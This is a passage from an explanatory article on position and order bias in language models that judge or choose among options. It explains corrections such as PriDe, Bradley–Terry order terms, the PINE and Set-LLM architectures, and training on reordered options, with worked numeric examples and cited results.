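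Another option is to change the answer format. Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes, asked for the full text of the answer, and used a small second model to match that text to one of the options. This added only about 3% to the computing time and reduced accuracy only slightly. Zheng and colleagues had advised against removing the letters because accuracy usually fell, but with most of their models they compared the probabilities of the option texts instead of letting the model write an answer.

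### Scoring options one at a time

A model that sees only one product at a time can't favour a place in the list. A shopping service could ask the model to score each pair of headphones out of ten, then recommend the pair with the highest score. Scores can also show that two answers are both bad, whereas a comparison, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out, can show only that one is better than the other.

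A model that scores each option separately can't compare them side by side, so it may miss a small difference and give them the same score. Suppose a judge gives any good answer a 9 seven times in ten and a 10 otherwise. Two good answers will then tie 58% of the time. Software often settles a tie by taking the first of the highest scores, as Python's `max` does, so the order effect returns even though the model has no position bias. A service can avoid this by choosing the cheaper of the tied products or picking one at random.

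Judges also differ in how strict they are, which matters when different judges score different answers. A lenient judge can then put a weak answer ahead of a better one. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates strictness together with quality. It sets the probability of a score $k$ at

$$P(\text{score} = k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k}(\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_m)\right)$$

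where $\theta$ is the ability of the system that wrote the answer, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question, $\alpha$ is the judge's strictness and $\tau_m$ is how hard it is to move up to score $m$. If one model scores every product, its strictness affects them all equally and the service can ignore it.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a developer can see the probability of each option letter, it may be possible to remove the part that comes from the letter itself. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2023, called PriDe. It treats each probability as the product of the model's general preference for the letter, known as its prior, and its preference for the option beside that letter:

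$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

To estimate the prior, the developer takes a few questions and rotates the options, so that each letter stands beside each option once. Every letter then gets the same total contribution from the options, and any remaining difference between letters must come from the prior. With $K$ rotations,

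$$P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \ln P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter})\right)$$

For all other questions, the developer asks once and divides each letter's probability by its prior.

A model picked the headphones 70% of the time when they came first and 45% when they came second, so letter A got 70% in one order and 55% in the other, while B got 30% and 45%. The formula gives a prior of 63% for A and 37% for B. If the model then gives A 55% and B 45% for two other products, dividing by the prior and rescaling changes this to 42% and 58%, which switches the recommendation to B.

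The method adds only about 15% to the number of calls when it rotates the options in 5% of a set of four-option questions. Across 20 models, the estimated prior was similar whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions, and a prior estimated on one subject usually worked on others. But the method needs the probabilities of the option letters, which weren't available for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

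PriDe doesn't need to separate bias toward a letter from bias toward a position. In an ordinary list, A is always first, so the prior includes both. But the estimate may be wrong for a prompt that labels the options differently.

A bias that varies between items is a bigger problem for PriDe, which applies one average prior to all of them. GPT-4o mini's preferred position depended on the quality of the résumés, and overall it chose the first candidate about 32% of the time. A correction based on that average would favour the first candidate in every comparison, even between excellent résumés, where the model already chose the first every time.

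In the 2026 study, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that PriDe raised the share of MT-Bench pairs on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders from 25.2% to 46.2%, but lowered the share on JudgeBench from 34.8% to 16.2%.

### Fewer flips or more balanced flips?

The earlier judge had mixed flips, 24 towards the first slot and six towards the second. A correction could change these to 15 each way. Each slot would then win half the time, but 30 verdicts would still depend on the order. Like randomisation, this is fairer to sellers but helps the customer little.

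Ok and colleagues tested whether real corrections do this. They compared PriDe with a method that asks each question with its options in the original and reversed order, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table shows average results for questions with more than two options. The accuracy gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest accuracy across the letters that can hold the correct answer. The last column shows how many more questions got the same wrong answer in every order.

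| Remedy | Flip rate | Lopsidedness of flips | Accuracy gap | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – |
| PriDe | No change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.3 points |
| Multiplying both orders | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then multiplying | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe made the flips more balanced but no rarer, because almost as many questions started flipping as stopped. If a model had exactly the same prior for every question, dividing it out would stop the flips altogether. PriDe and multiplication did about equally well on the accuracy gap, but only multiplication made individual answers more stable.

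Multiplying the two orders made answers more stable but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose by more than twice as much. In nine out of ten of those cases, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often.

Reversing the options also cancels only some kinds of bias. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C. If a model's bias falls steadily from A to D, an option that gains in one order loses equally in the other. But if the model is biased toward both ends of the list, an option that moves from A to D benefits in both orders. On average, about half of a model's letter preference remained after reversal.

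### Correcting a whole set of judgments

A leaderboard can tolerate some wrong verdicts if the final ranking is right. Its developers can therefore estimate a judge's order bias from all the verdicts together by adding an order term, $b$, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{1-P(\text{first wins})} = \theta_{\text{first}} - \theta_{\text{second}} + b$$

The two $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the answers, and $b$ is positive if the judge favours the first slot. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated $b$ at 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If two answers were equally strong, the first would win about 75% of the time with the Qwen model and about 21% with the Gemini model.

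If a judge compares only two answers and always sees them in the same order, nobody can estimate $b$. In the headphones example, the first order's total of 0.85 could mean a better product and no bias, or equal products and a strong bias. The reversed order gives −0.20, and the two totals together are enough to estimate $b$.

With more than two systems, the order term can be estimated even if the judge never sees any pair in both orders. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requires a closed loop of comparisons in which the order terms don't cancel. Suppose X always appears before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z, and the left side of the formula is 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 for these pairs. The first two values add up to the quality gap between X and Z plus two order terms, and the third is the same gap plus one order term. The order term is therefore 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.1 = 0.5.

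This calculation relies on the formula being exactly right, so swapping the order within each pair is safer. If every new system appears first and every old one second, the order terms cancel in every loop, and a bias towards the first slot cannot be distinguished from real improvement.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, covering both orders. They then simulated a badly designed test by using five order-sensitive judges and swapping the order in only 5% of comparisons. Predictions of human preferences became much worse when the statistical model had no term for order, but stayed stable when it had a separate order term for each judge.

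Estimating a separate order term for each judge matters because judges differ in their order bias. *Accounting for Bias* estimated the average order term on MT-Bench at −0.165, so the first of two equal answers would win about 46% of the time. (The upper end of its printed confidence interval, +0.076, is probably a misprint for −0.076.) The standard deviation between judges was 0.337, about twice the average. Correcting for order, answer length and favouritism towards related models changed which system ranked higher in about 10% of pairs.

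Averaging the results from both orders differs somewhat from this correction. Suppose the better of two answers has an advantage of 1 and the order term is 2. The better answer wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 61%. Without the order bias, it would win 73%. The average still favours the better answer but understates the difference, by more when the judge's bias is stronger.

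The order term also doesn't correct biases that move with the answer. A long answer stays long in either position, so comparisons alone can't show whether a judge rewards length or the longer answers are better. Xu and colleagues found that even 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. They had to show the judge shorter and longer versions of the same content to separate the two explanations.

Political scientists can likewise estimate the average gain from being listed first, but an election office couldn't fairly subtract that average from Cohen's votes. The gain varies between candidates and races, and nobody knows how large it was for Cohen.

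### Networks that ignore the order

Order affects a transformer through its causal mask and position encoding, so researchers have redesigned both. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PINE, which works on existing models without further training. When a model chooses among product descriptions, PINE keeps the word order within each description but lets each one draw on all the others, including later ones. It then repositions the descriptions by their relevance to the text the model is processing, with the most relevant placed nearest. Relevance doesn't depend on the original order, so reordering the descriptions doesn't change the answer.

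The paper reports that PINE raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 78.9% to 87.6%. This probably overstates the gain. Without PINE, the model scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second. A random mixture should therefore score about 84%, which would make the gain about 3.5 points. PINE also doubled the running time for pairs of answers and increased it about eightfold for 20 documents, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code.

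*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) avoids most of this extra computation but requires retraining the model. It numbers the words of every option from the same starting position and prevents the options from drawing directly on one another. The rest of the prompt, including the question, can draw on all the options, so the model can compare them there.

The researchers tested Set-LLM versions of five models with up to about eight billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of science questions, an ordinary version of Gemma 2B averaged 56.3% accuracy across all option orders but got only 26.9% of the questions right in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 65.0% on both measures. Set-LLM had the higher average accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The researchers had to test it with more precise arithmetic than usual to keep its answers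 identical across orders, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

Both methods require access to the network's inner workings, so a shop that rents a commercial model can't apply them itself. Developers also have to mark which parts of a prompt are interchangeable and avoid numbering them. If two products are equally good, the choice must depend on something else, perhaps a familiar brand name.

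### Training on reordered options

Training can also teach an ordinary network to choose the same option whatever order the options are in. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues showed models each question with its options in several orders, and rewarded them for answering correctly and for choosing the same option each time. They compared each answer's reward with the average over all the orders, so a model couldn't do well just by answering correctly in a favourable order.

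After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both orders for 85.5% of MT-Bench pairs when it didn't write out its reasoning, up from 25.2%. When it did, the figure rose from 68.2% to 88.0%. But the same kind of training without the special rules for order reached 80.6%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, those rules raised the figure only from 90.6% to 91.6%.

On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, the trained Llama model still gave the same verdict in both orders for only 58.3% of pairs. It did so for 79.0% when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the positions changed, so most of the remaining bias was positional.

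The model may also have learned to handle only the kind of reordering it was trained on. On another benchmark, its answers were consistent for 87.2% of pairs when letters and positions changed together, as in training, but for less than 70% when only one of them changed.

### Giving the chooser more information

Election offices can add party labels to the ballot, which give voters another basis for choosing without changing the order of the names. In North Carolina's judicial races, for example, reversing the party order had no detectable effect when the ballot showed party labels. However, some voters will follow the label and pay less attention to the candidate.

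Better product descriptions can help a model in a similar way. GPT-5.4 nano picked the working tool much more often when the registry listed each tool's limits in separate fields. Unlike a probability correction, this gives the model a better basis for its choice. But extra information can also introduce a new bias, as the best-seller claim did for headphones, and no description can help a model choose between identical products.
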